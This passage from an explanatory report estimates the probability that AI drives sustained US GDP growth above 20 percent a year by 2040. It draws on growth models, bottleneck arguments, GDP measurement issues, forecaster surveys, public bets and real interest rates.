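Here β is the percentage by which output rises when all the inputs that companies can build rise by 1 percent. The return to research, r, is the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. It is below 1 because ideas become harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for r from work on the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

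Today companies can build capital but not workers, so β is about 0.4 and the sum is 0.72. Doubling capital and research effort then multiplies output by 2^0.72, or about 1.65. Because output less than doubles, the next doubling of inputs takes longer, and growth slows. If companies could build workers too, β would be about 1 and the sum 1.32. Each doubling of inputs would then multiply output by about 2.5, and the next doubling would come sooner. The sum stays above 1 even if β falls to 0.7, so growth could still accelerate if some inputs, such as land, could not be built.

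Research on AI itself could form a faster loop, in which better AI finds algorithms that improve AI further. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled an economy with two loops that reinforce each other. In one, technological progress in one sector helps research in others. In the other, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, the point where output in the model becomes infinite.

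That simulation starts from complete automation of software research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead asked whether AI research is already close to sustaining its own acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. For progress to accelerate without more researchers or computing power, a one-point rise in the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, therefore has roughly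 60 percent of the strength it needs. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and note that the gain has been rising, so the loop could become strong enough soon.

Even then, the acceleration might stop early. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient and can't improve the other, total efficiency only doubles. AI is likely to help most where it can check its results with little computing power, as in making existing code run faster. Designing a new kind of model is harder, because researchers may need a large experiment to find out whether it works.

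Better AI research would also not necessarily speed up economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output elsewhere. An AI system could become very good at optimising code while a shortage of data limited its ability to run a building site. National growth would then change little, even if scores on AI companies' own benchmarks rose quickly.

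Automating ordinary production therefore matters more for growth than automating research. Trammell and Korinek similarly find in their review of the literature that growth would rise dramatically if machines could produce more machines without human help, even if research were not automated. Automated research would speed up this rise but might not cause it alone.

### What other growth models find

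Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines take over increasingly complex tasks as technology advances. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually do all of it and labour stops being scarce. Growth then rises to about 18 percent a year in one scenario, just below this report's 20 percent threshold. If some tasks are always too complex for machines, people are still needed in production and growth stays lower.

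Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, adds the decision to invest. Spending on chips and software raises effective computing power, which determines how many tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. In a model of this kind, large investments can pay off before AI can do everything, but the results depend on how much computing each task needs. Harford (2025) reports in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that Epoch AI has suggested growth could exceed 20 percent a year under certain preconditions.

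Korinek and colleagues reach 15 percent growth in their extreme scenario with far less automation. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. The growth comes from automating so much work within a few years. Faster research raises output per worker by less than 1 percent, because laboratories still need people for physical tasks. The model stops at 2030, so it can't show whether 15 percent growth would last. It also leaves out advances in robots and some of the feedback between research and automation, so Korinek and colleagues regard their estimate of research's contribution as a lower bound.

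### When some tasks stay manual

Charles Jones argues that even very capable AI could raise growth only slowly because of "weak links". Production needs many tasks, and the ones that improve slowest hold back the rest. A hospital with perfect diagnostic software still needs people to move patients and operate on them.

Weak links also fit the steady growth of the past. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines have improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Automation shifted tasks from people to these machines, yet total growth stayed near 2 percent because people still did much of the work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports Jones and Tonetti's forecast that output will be just 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become visible only after 2100. The draft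 carries a warning that its numbers will change, and Jones's fastest scenario, described earlier, is far higher, so weak links alone do not settle how fast an economy can grow.

The tasks that remain expensive matter more when companies and customers can't easily replace them with cheaper ones. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, making one task 10 percent cheaper than another leads people to use only about 5 percent more of it. Total spending on the cheaper task falls, and a growing share of the budget goes to the tasks that remain expensive.

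Suppose AI can do tasks that account for 90 percent of spending, and the other 10 percent stay manual. With an elasticity of 0.5, the manual share of spending becomes

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × √c),

where c is the cost of an automated task relative to a manual one. The table also shows how much output grows if displaced workers can move freely into the remaining jobs.

| Cost of automated tasks relative to manual ones | Share of spending on manual tasks | Output compared with the start |
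|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 1 time |
| One-tenth | 26% | 7 times |
| One-hundredth | 53% | 28 times |
| One-thousandth | 78% | 61 times |
| Almost zero | Almost 100% | 100 times |

Each further fall in the cost of the tasks AI can do raises output by less, because those tasks take a shrinking share of spending. Progress on them can't raise output more than 100-fold, but output has already risen 28-fold by the time manual work takes half of all spending. A bottleneck can therefore limit output and still allow many years of growth above 20 percent before output nears the limit.

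The ceiling falls quickly as the share of tasks that stay manual rises. It also depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs, because extra workers can get more of the manual tasks done. The next table assumes that automated tasks become almost free.

| Tasks that stay manual | Maximum output if nobody changes jobs | Maximum output if workers move freely | Annual growth if the larger gain takes 10 years | If it takes 25 years |
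|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 15% | 6% |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times | 32% | 12% |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | 58% | 20% |

On the same assumptions, five years of 20 percent growth would require AI to make a little over a third of all tasks almost free in that time if every displaced worker moved straight into the remaining jobs. If none of them moved, AI would have to make about 60 percent of tasks almost free.

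These calculations are optimistic. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises GDP in 2030 by only about a third. The gain is limited because cognitive work is only part of the economy, AI is not free, and it takes time to build new capital and for workers to change jobs. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in that scenario, partly because a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician.

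Steady automation can also produce unremarkable growth for a very long time. Suppose AI makes one percent of today's tasks almost free every year and displaced workers move freely to other tasks. Output grows by about 2 percent in the first year, by 4 percent once half the tasks are automated, and by 20 percent only when about a tenth are left. So 2 percent growth today is consistent with an explosion later or with no explosion at all. Which one happens depends on how quickly AI can take over the most difficult tasks, and we can't learn that from 150 years of aggregate growth data.

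The elasticity is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour, while Korinek and colleagues note that some estimates for substitution between tasks are above 1. If the elasticity between tasks is above 1, people would spend more on automated tasks as they became cheaper, and the bottleneck would weaken. Estimates based on small price changes may also be a poor guide to what people would do if a service became a thousand times cheaper.

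### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI could cause a growth explosion in theory, and they expect its abilities to keep improving rapidly. Moll and Imas show that an ordinary textbook growth model produces such an explosion once machines replace labour. Their objection is that the model hides assumptions that are unlikely to hold together in practice. They list five:

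1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates, rather than on messy jobs, goods they value for human contact, or goods that need scarce physical inputs.
3. Customers buy the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks made possible by AI do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

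They consider growth above 10 percent in rich countries extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline, and Moll has bet against a growth explosion. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

Five years of 20 percent growth probably doesn't require meeting the full list of conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu's model reaches 30 percent growth without any automated research. Spending can also shift a long way toward manual work before growth stops, as the earlier table shows. Fast automation across the economy and enough investment to support it are much harder to do without.

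#### Robots and physical work

AI that works only on a computer leaves building, cleaning, nursing and repair to people. These jobs vary from hour to hour, so experience with robots that weld the same joint all day is little help in making one that can do a plumber's work under an old sink.

Robots also raise the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot for work such as spot welding at around $100,000. If half of all AI workers needed one, the average cost would rise from $37,500 to $87,500. The investment share needed for 20 percent growth would then rise from 25 to 46 percent, even if nothing wore out. Mass production would probably lower the price, and a robot that worked day and night could replace several people. But people would still have to build the factories that made the first large batch of robots.

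Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that a gap between office work and physical work would last long enough to prevent explosive growth. They think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible delay between AI's first visible effect on the economy and full automation. Because a delay that long could outlast the next 10 or 15 years, their argument is weak against forecasts for that period. Moll and Imas could be right about those years even if explosive growth comes later this century.

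#### Energy, land and new capital

The economy could grow many times over before it reached the planet's physical limits on energy and land. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and roads cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land.

The speed of construction is a more serious limit. If each unit of output needed as much energy as before, five years of 20 percent growth would require 2.5 times the energy supply. Power stations, transmission lines and chip factories each take years to plan and build, and all of them would have to expand together. AI could shorten the design work and perhaps run the building sites, but it couldn't make concrete set much faster.

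Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China grew by about 15 percent in its best year, so growth of 30 percent would be only twice as fast. This comparison makes 30 percent look easier to reach than it is, because China could buy proven equipment from abroad. They also use the history of world growth to estimate a 40 percent chance that a new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower this figure substantially because output seems to respond strongly to extra capital and labour, and because replacing people with AI workers could bring fast growth for a while even if a bottleneck appeared later.

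#### Regulation and trust

A government could slow growth without banning AI. If a law lets AI diagnose patients but requires a doctor to approve each diagnosis, approval becomes a manual task that limits the whole service. Unreliable AI would have the same effect without any law, since companies would pay people to check its work. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth might not happen if a quarter of tasks stayed manual and the elasticity of substitution were as low as one-third. Output could then never exceed eight times its starting level.

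They still think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because any country that allowed AI would gain so much wealth and military power. They cite England, which once banned skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s the government had given up. This is good evidence that technology spreads across borders despite bans. It is less relevant to hospitals, courts and building permits, where a country regulates its own people and can enforce the rules. Ten-year delays in these areas would spread out much of the growth.

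#### Customers and investors

If AI replaces workers, wages may stop growing just as output starts growing much faster. The extra income would then go to the owners of capital, who may not want to spend it on what AI can make.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people have many unmet wants, since most could consume what their country's richest residents already do. Investment is also a form of demand. In an economy that puts a third or more of its output into chips, robots and power stations, companies buy much of what other companies make. They will do so only while they expect customers for the final products, so demand could collapse if they lost confidence.

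#### Cyberattacks

An attack would have to be enormous to cancel growth of this size directly. Cutting one year's growth from 20 to 10 percent means losing a twelfth of that year's output, equivalent to stopping the entire economy for a month. Caution might reduce growth more than the attacks themselves. A power company that fears intruders could keep AI away from its control systems for years, which would slow automation in an industry that all the others depend on.

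### Why GDP might miss part of an AI boom

A product adds to real GDP growth in proportion to its share of spending, so one whose price collapses can soon add little, even if its output keeps growing fast. Suppose AI services make up 1 percent of GDP and their quantity triples every year, which is growth of 200 percent. In the first year they add about 2 percentage points to GDP growth. If their price falls by 80 percent a year, spending on them drops to about 0.6 percent of GDP after the first year. Tripling their quantity then adds about 1.2 points in the second year and 0.7 in the third.

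Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* reports that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, while computing capacity grew by more than 200 percent a year. The 2025 spending is still only about 0.7 percent of GDP. With that weight, another tripling of capacity would add about 1.5 percentage points to growth if all of it counted as final output. Much of it doesn't, because statisticians subtract imported chips and treat AI services that businesses buy as an input, like the flour in a loaf of bread. Those services raise GDP only through what the businesses go on to sell.

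A low weight can be correct. If bread became a hundred times cheaper, people would eat only a little more of it, and most of the benefit would be the money they saved. Similarly, the millionth AI-written report may be worth very little. The low weight would then reflect that the economy has become much better at producing something people already have enough of.

The figures do miss some gains, however. Statisticians may add a new product to their price surveys only after its price has fallen steeply, and so miss the early gains. They also have trouble valuing things people get for free. Past errors of this kind seem to have been modest. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised US growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014. They think statistics offices would be unlikely to overlook growth of 30 percent.

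AI could cause more problems for GDP statistics than free websites did, because it could simultaneously change almost everything people buy. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) examines how loosely real GDP tracks technology. Anson Ho, who shared the essay, summarizes it as saying that technological progress could in principle speed up by many orders of magnitude with little change in GDP growth. In that case, forecasters could not infer either the pace of technology or GDP growth from the other.

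Measured growth depends on which prices are used, as it did with Equatorial Guinea's oil. Suppose AI services start at 1 percent of the economy, their quantity rises a thousandfold and their price falls by 99.9 percent, while everything else stays the same. The economy becomes about eleven times as large at the old prices, but grows by only about 1 percent at the new ones. A chained index gives a figure in between, depending on how spending changed along the way. A forecast of 20 percent growth in official GDP is therefore also a forecast about prices, and it could be wrong even if AI took over most of the work that people do today.

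## Turn the evidence into a probability

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that US real GDP will grow by an average of more than 20 percent a year, measured from its previous peak, over five years ending by December 2040. No rich country has ever done this, so most of the probability has to come from AI. A simple way to estimate it is to consider two cases, one where AI does nearly all the work people do today and one where it doesn't.

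### Combine three estimates

1. Write down the country, the threshold and the deadline.
2. Estimate a, the chance that AI does nearly all work early enough to leave room for the growth. Five years have to fit in before the end of 2040, so the date that matters here is the end of 2035.
3. Estimate f, the chance of growth above the threshold if that happens.
4. For the other case, use h, the small historical rate.

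The probability is then

a × f + (1 − a) × h.

With illustrative values of 30 percent for a, 20 percent for f and 0.2 percent for h, this gives

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.002 = 0.0614,

or about 6 percent. The 0.2 percent is the historical rate for one five-year block. Nearly three blocks fit in before 2040, but counting them all would add only about 0.3 percentage points.

| Change to the example | a | f | h | Result |
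|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| Automation less likely | 10% | 20% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Automation more likely | 60% | 20% | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| Fast growth less likely after automation | 30% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Fast growth more likely after automation | 30% | 50% | 0.2% | 15.1% |
| Historical rate of zero | 30% | 20% | 0% | 6.0% |
| Historical rate ten times as high | 30% | 20% | 2% | 7.4% |

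Doubling *a* has almost the same effect as doubling *f*, but *f* matters more because its range of reasonable values is wider. Published views of *f* run from a few percent or less to about 50 percent. The historical rate hardly affects the result, even though it is the only one of the three that comes from counting past cases.

Two cases may be too few, so a forecaster can add a third for partial automation. According to a passage that Cunningham quotes, world growth in Epoch AI's GATE model can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. However, another passage gives 12 percent growth with 40 percent of tasks automated. If the third case has a 40 percent chance, and fast growth has a 1 percent chance within it, the estimate rises from 6.1 to 6.5 percent.

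### The chance of near-complete automation

Forecasters who follow AI closely disagree about the timing, though by less than one might expect. In a November 2026 debate, Ege Erdil, co-author of the growth model described earlier, put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, put it at more than 50 percent (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so his chance of full automation by 2035 is below 50 percent. If an intelligence explosion would lead to full automation within a few years, his chance is also at least around 20 percent. The 30 percent in the example is within that range, and Kokotajlo's figure would be higher.

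The Forecasting Research Institute put a related question to a broader group in the survey described earlier. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and about 400 members of the public. They spent an average of eight hours on the survey. One of their tasks was to assign probabilities to three descriptions of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

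- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

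Economists gave the three scenarios average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent and the public gave it 18 percent. The survey closed in February 2026, before most of that year's advances, and only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed it. The scenarios also describe what AI could do, while growth depends on what employers use it for, and that use may come years later.

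### The chance of fast growth after automation

The same survey asked for growth forecasts, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario came true. The table shows the forecasts for average US growth from 2045 to 2049. "AI experts" combines the company employees and the policy researchers.

| Group | Median forecast | Median in the rapid scenario | Chance of growth above 10% | Same chance in the rapid scenario |
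|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

Economists and superforecasters expect growth of only 3.5 to 4 percent a year two decades after AI overtakes people at most tasks. Economists most often cited slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. But they are not very confident. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 10th-to-90th percentile range was 1 to 7 percent a year.

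The researchers estimated the chances of growth above 10 percent by fitting a curve to three points from each respondent, so the estimates depend partly on the curve's shape. Growth above 20 percent must be less likely still, so most of these respondents would find the 20 percent used for f in the example much too high. An economist who gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, and growth above 20 percent a 2 percent chance within it, would get an overall probability of about half a percent.

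Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by splitting the variation in long-run forecasts by source, and found that different expectations about the effects of AI capabilities explained more of it than different expectations about the capabilities themselves. Better evidence about AI's abilities may therefore do little to settle the argument about growth. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups still disagree, even when they have an incentive to find common ground, because they start from different beliefs.

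Moll and Imas, for example, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they doubt that double-digit growth will follow soon. By contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives. Their deadline is 60 years later than the one in the example. Erdil has also said that his own timelines for 30 percent growth are longer than those of the GATE model, which he helped build, so the model's output under one set of assumptions is not his forecast.

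The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) provides little evidence about f, even though world productivity grows by only about 2.7 percent a year in its most transformative scenario. That scenario assumes a repeat of the fastest ten-year productivity growth that economies have achieved in the past, so it could not have produced an unprecedented result. It shows what a very good outcome within past experience would look like.

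### Anthropic's scenarios as yearly growth

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives US GDP in 2030, in 2025 prices, for the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. The figures imply that GDP was about $31 trillion at the start of 2026. The table converts each 2030 level into average growth over the four years. The shares of work are from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

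| Scenario | Share of tasks AI is used for by 2030 | GDP in 2030 | Average growth over four years | Growth in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | $34.1 trillion | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | $36.3 trillion | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | $44.4 trillion | 9.4% | 16.6% |

Korinek and colleagues report growth of 15.4 percent for the last year of the extreme scenario. This is a logarithmic rate, equal to ordinary annual growth of 16.6 percent. Even in this scenario, growth over the four years averages less than half the 20 percent threshold. If the last year were the first of a five-year episode, growth would have to average about 21 percent over the next four years for the episode to reach the threshold.

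The scenarios have no probabilities, so they can't supply a value for a or f. About 10 percent of the US adults in Anthropic's survey gave answers in line with the extreme scenario, but the growth rates came from the model. The respondents answered questions about AI's abilities, its use and how long displaced workers would take to find jobs.

Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

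### The bet of August 2026

On 15 and 16 August 2026, five people agreed on a public bet about US growth. The philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen are betting on fast growth, against Ben Moll and Andrew Ho. The first three win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier.

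| Fast-growth side | Stake | Other side | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | $10,000 | Moll | $40,000 |
| Albanie | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |
| Cohen | $25,000 | Ho | $100,000 |

The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* document uses the Bureau of Economic Analysis's official figures to settle the bet, and the fast-growth side wins as soon as a release shows a qualifying quarter. If the figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate. Later revisions don't reopen the bet. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. Payments rise with consumer prices, and if MacAskill wins, Moll's $40,000 goes to a charity working on AI safety or other catastrophic risks. Nobody has put money in escrow, so payment depends on the parties' reputations.

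The fast-growth side would win this bet if growth matched the last year of Anthropic's extreme scenario, since the US population grows by less than 1 percent a year. That growth would still fall far short of the definition of sustained growth used here.

### What the odds reveal

Each dollar on the fast-growth side stands to win four. If p is the chance of fast growth, the bet breaks even when

4 × p = 1 − p,

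which gives p = 20 percent. This is a boundary between the two sides and not an estimate that they share. At face value, the fast-growth side thinks the chance is above 20 percent and the other side thinks it is below. Moll's writing suggests a figure far below 20 percent, but the odds alone would be the same if Moll believed 19 percent.

Even the 20 percent break-even chance is uncertain, because money may be worth less to people in a booming economy. If a dollar is worth half as much to the bettors when growth explodes, the break-even chance rises to 33 percent. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen would then need to put the chance above 33 percent to favor the bet, while Moll and Ho could accept it even if they thought the chance was 30 percent. Adjusting the payments for inflation doesn't solve this. The fast-growth side also has to consider whether it could collect its winnings after such a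 large change in the world.

The size of the stakes is hard to interpret too. Ho put up five-sixths of one side's money, which might reflect strong confidence or just more money to spare. People may also bet for publicity or to make a point. The five bettors chose themselves, so they are not a sample of informed opinion.

Public bets are still useful because they make people state exactly what they disagree about. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* repeats its author's line that "a bet is a tax on bullshit", although the author thinks both sides here are sincere. The author would side with Moll.

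The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Robin Hanson may have joined the bet later. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) summarises a roundup by the economist Arnold Kling, which places Patel on the fast-growth side and Hanson on the other. According to the article, Moll's side would pay $80,000 or receive $20,000. Neither Patel nor Hanson is named in the August terms, under which Moll would pay $40,000 or receive $10,000. The doubled stakes are consistent with one more $10,000 bet at the same odds, but the article is a second-hand account and doesn't include revised terms, so their participation is unconfirmed.

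### Earlier bets on world output

Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth dramatically, made two bets in 2023 on 30 percent growth in world output. The economist Bryan Caplan took the other side of one and gives the terms of both in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Caplan later made a different bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and describes it in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

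| Bet | Event | Deadline | Stakes | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US output per person 15% above its previous peak within a year | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |
| Barnett against Ted Sanders | World output or energy use 30% above its previous peak in one year | Start of 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000 | 20% |
| Barnett against Caplan | World output 30% above its previous peak in one year | Start of 2043 | $500 against $2,000 | 20% |
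| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |

The first three bets all have odds of four to one, even though their events and deadlines are very different. People who disagree widely can settle on a round number like this for almost any question, which is another reason not to treat the odds as precise beliefs.

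In Barnett and Caplan's bet, the loser pays what the original sum would be worth if it had been invested in the US stock market in July 2023. Caplan explains that $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right. Tying the payment to share prices helps keep it from losing its value in a boom, provided that share prices rise along with output.

Karnofsky's bet requires slower growth than the others, an average of 7.2 percent a year to quadruple output in 20 years. Karnofsky also wins if output falls by half, so the odds cover catastrophe as well as rapid growth. Caplan decides the outcome and has promised to count production that official statistics miss, such as goods that autonomous AI systems make for their own purposes.

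Caplan's main argument against explosive growth is that many separate bottlenecks, especially political ones, would slow it. Caplan doubts that any AI could persuade regulators to approve everything at once in a country where a building permit can take ten years. Barnett bases the case for explosive growth on how quickly companies can copy AI workers. None of the four bets requires growth to last five years, so winning one would not show that sustained growth above 20 percent had happened.

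### Real interest rates

Bond prices reflect the views of many more people than a bet does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates should rise sharply if investors expect AI to transform the economy soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. A standard formula for the real interest rate r is

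r = ρ + θ × g,

where g is expected growth in consumption per person, ρ measures how much people prefer income now to income later, and θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 20 percent gives 21 percent.

Fear of extinction would raise rates too, since people have less reason to save if they don't expect to live to spend the money. High rates therefore could not show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction, but low rates would suggest that they expected neither. Share prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises future profits, while higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today.

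Chow and colleagues tested the link with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. These periods overlap heavily, so there are fewer independent observations than appear in the charts. Using inflation forecasts for 89 countries, they also found a positive relationship between real rates and expected growth as measured by surveys. But expected growth was nowhere near 20 percent in any country in these data, so applying the relationship to an AI boom is a large extrapolation.

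Low real interest rates can rule out a widespread belief that a boom is likely, but not a belief that it has a small chance. Suppose consumption grows by 2 percent a year for 15 years, unless a boom raises growth to 20 percent for five of them. With θ at 1, certainty about the boom would raise the real rate on a 15-year bond by 5.7 percentage points. A 50 percent chance would raise it by 2.2 points, and a 6 percent chance by only 0.2. Ordinary movements in the bond market would hide a change that small.

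The argument also assumes that investors have thought about AI and are right. If most of them have never seriously considered a growth explosion, low rates show only that. Other assumptions are open to challenge as well:

- Households may not share in the growth. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which pushes rates down.
- Consumption could lag far behind output while companies put most of the extra output into chips and power stations.
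- Rates also respond to government debt, central banks and ageing populations.
- Borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if the investment never pays off.

These objections weaken the evidence in both directions, so a forecaster should adjust f only a little for the level of interest rates.

### Common errors

Counting rebounds as new growth inflates the historical rate. If Kuwait's recovery from the 1991 war counted as an episode, developed economies would have one case in 455 five-year blocks instead of none, and Laplace's rule would give a probability of 0.4 percent instead of 0.2 percent. This change barely affects the final estimate, but it would double a forecast based on history alone.

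It is also a mistake to treat zero past cases as zero probability, and the size of the error depends on which term is set to zero. Setting the historical rate to zero lowers the probability in the example from 6.1 to 6.0 percent. Setting f to zero, on the grounds that no rich country has ever grown so fast, lowers it to 0.14 percent. But no rich country has ever automated nearly all of its work either, so the record can't justify setting f to zero.

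Double counting is harder to notice. A forecaster who gets 6 percent from the formula and then averages it with the historical rate of 0.2 percent ends up with about 3 percent. This counts history twice, because the formula already included it. Using expert forecasts can also count history twice. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey cited historical growth rates as a reason for their answers, so their forecasts and the historical record are not independent evidence. Moll's bet and the essay in which Moll explains it are not independent of each other either.

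A probability for 15 percent growth can't be used unchanged for 20 or 30 percent. In the older of the two historical counts, only about half of the country-years that reached 15 percent also reached 20, and fewer than a tenth reached 30. If someone gives the fast-growth side of the August bet a 10 percent chance, halving that for the 20 percent threshold gives 5 percent. If a third of such years led to a five-year average above 20 percent, the chance of a sustained episode would be under 2 percent. A deadline of 2040 instead of 2033 would raise it. These adjustments might also be too large for AI, because an economy that had removed the main limits on growth could pass 20 percent soon after passing 15.

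### Early signs

Some developments would be evidence about automation and others about its effect on growth, so it helps to decide in advance which estimate each one should change.

| Sign | Benchmark | Estimate to change |
|---|---|---|
| Robots do ordinary physical work at human speed and cost | Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027 | Raise a |
| Companies hand whole jobs to AI | Fewer than one in five US firms used AI at all, the World Bank reported in June 2026 | Raise a |
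| Workers' share of national income falls by several points | 60% now, and 56% or 45% by 2030 in Anthropic's substantial and extreme scenarios | Raise a |
| Total factor productivity grows by more than 2% a year for several years | About 1% a year now | Raise f |
| GDP grows by more than 5% in a year that does not follow a recession | 4.7% in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom | Raise both |
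| Long-term real interest rates rise by 2 points or more with no other clear cause | The 15-year bond example above | Raise f slightly |
| AI does much more of the work, but productivity growth stays near 1% for years | Slow adoption can no longer explain the low growth | Lower f |

Heavy investment in AI is not one of these signs, though it can look like one. According to an article excerpted by EconoTimes, AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters through September 2026. That growth came from building data centres rather than from using AI, and it will end once spending stops rising, even if spending stays high.

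Weak growth in 2027 would not be strong evidence against a later boom. In Korinek and colleagues' model, almost all of the difference between the modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027, and the two are easy to tell apart by 2030.

How far a sign should move the estimate depends on how much more likely the sign is if sustained fast growth is coming than if it isn't. Suppose US growth reaches 6 percent in 2029, and the forecaster judges this to be four times as likely if sustained fast growth is coming as if it isn't. If the estimate was 6.1 percent beforehand, the odds were 0.065 to 1. Multiplying by four gives 0.26 to 1, or a probability of about 21 percent. If productivity also rose sharply that year, the forecaster should not multiply by four again, since faster productivity growth would be much of the reason GDP grew by 6 percent.
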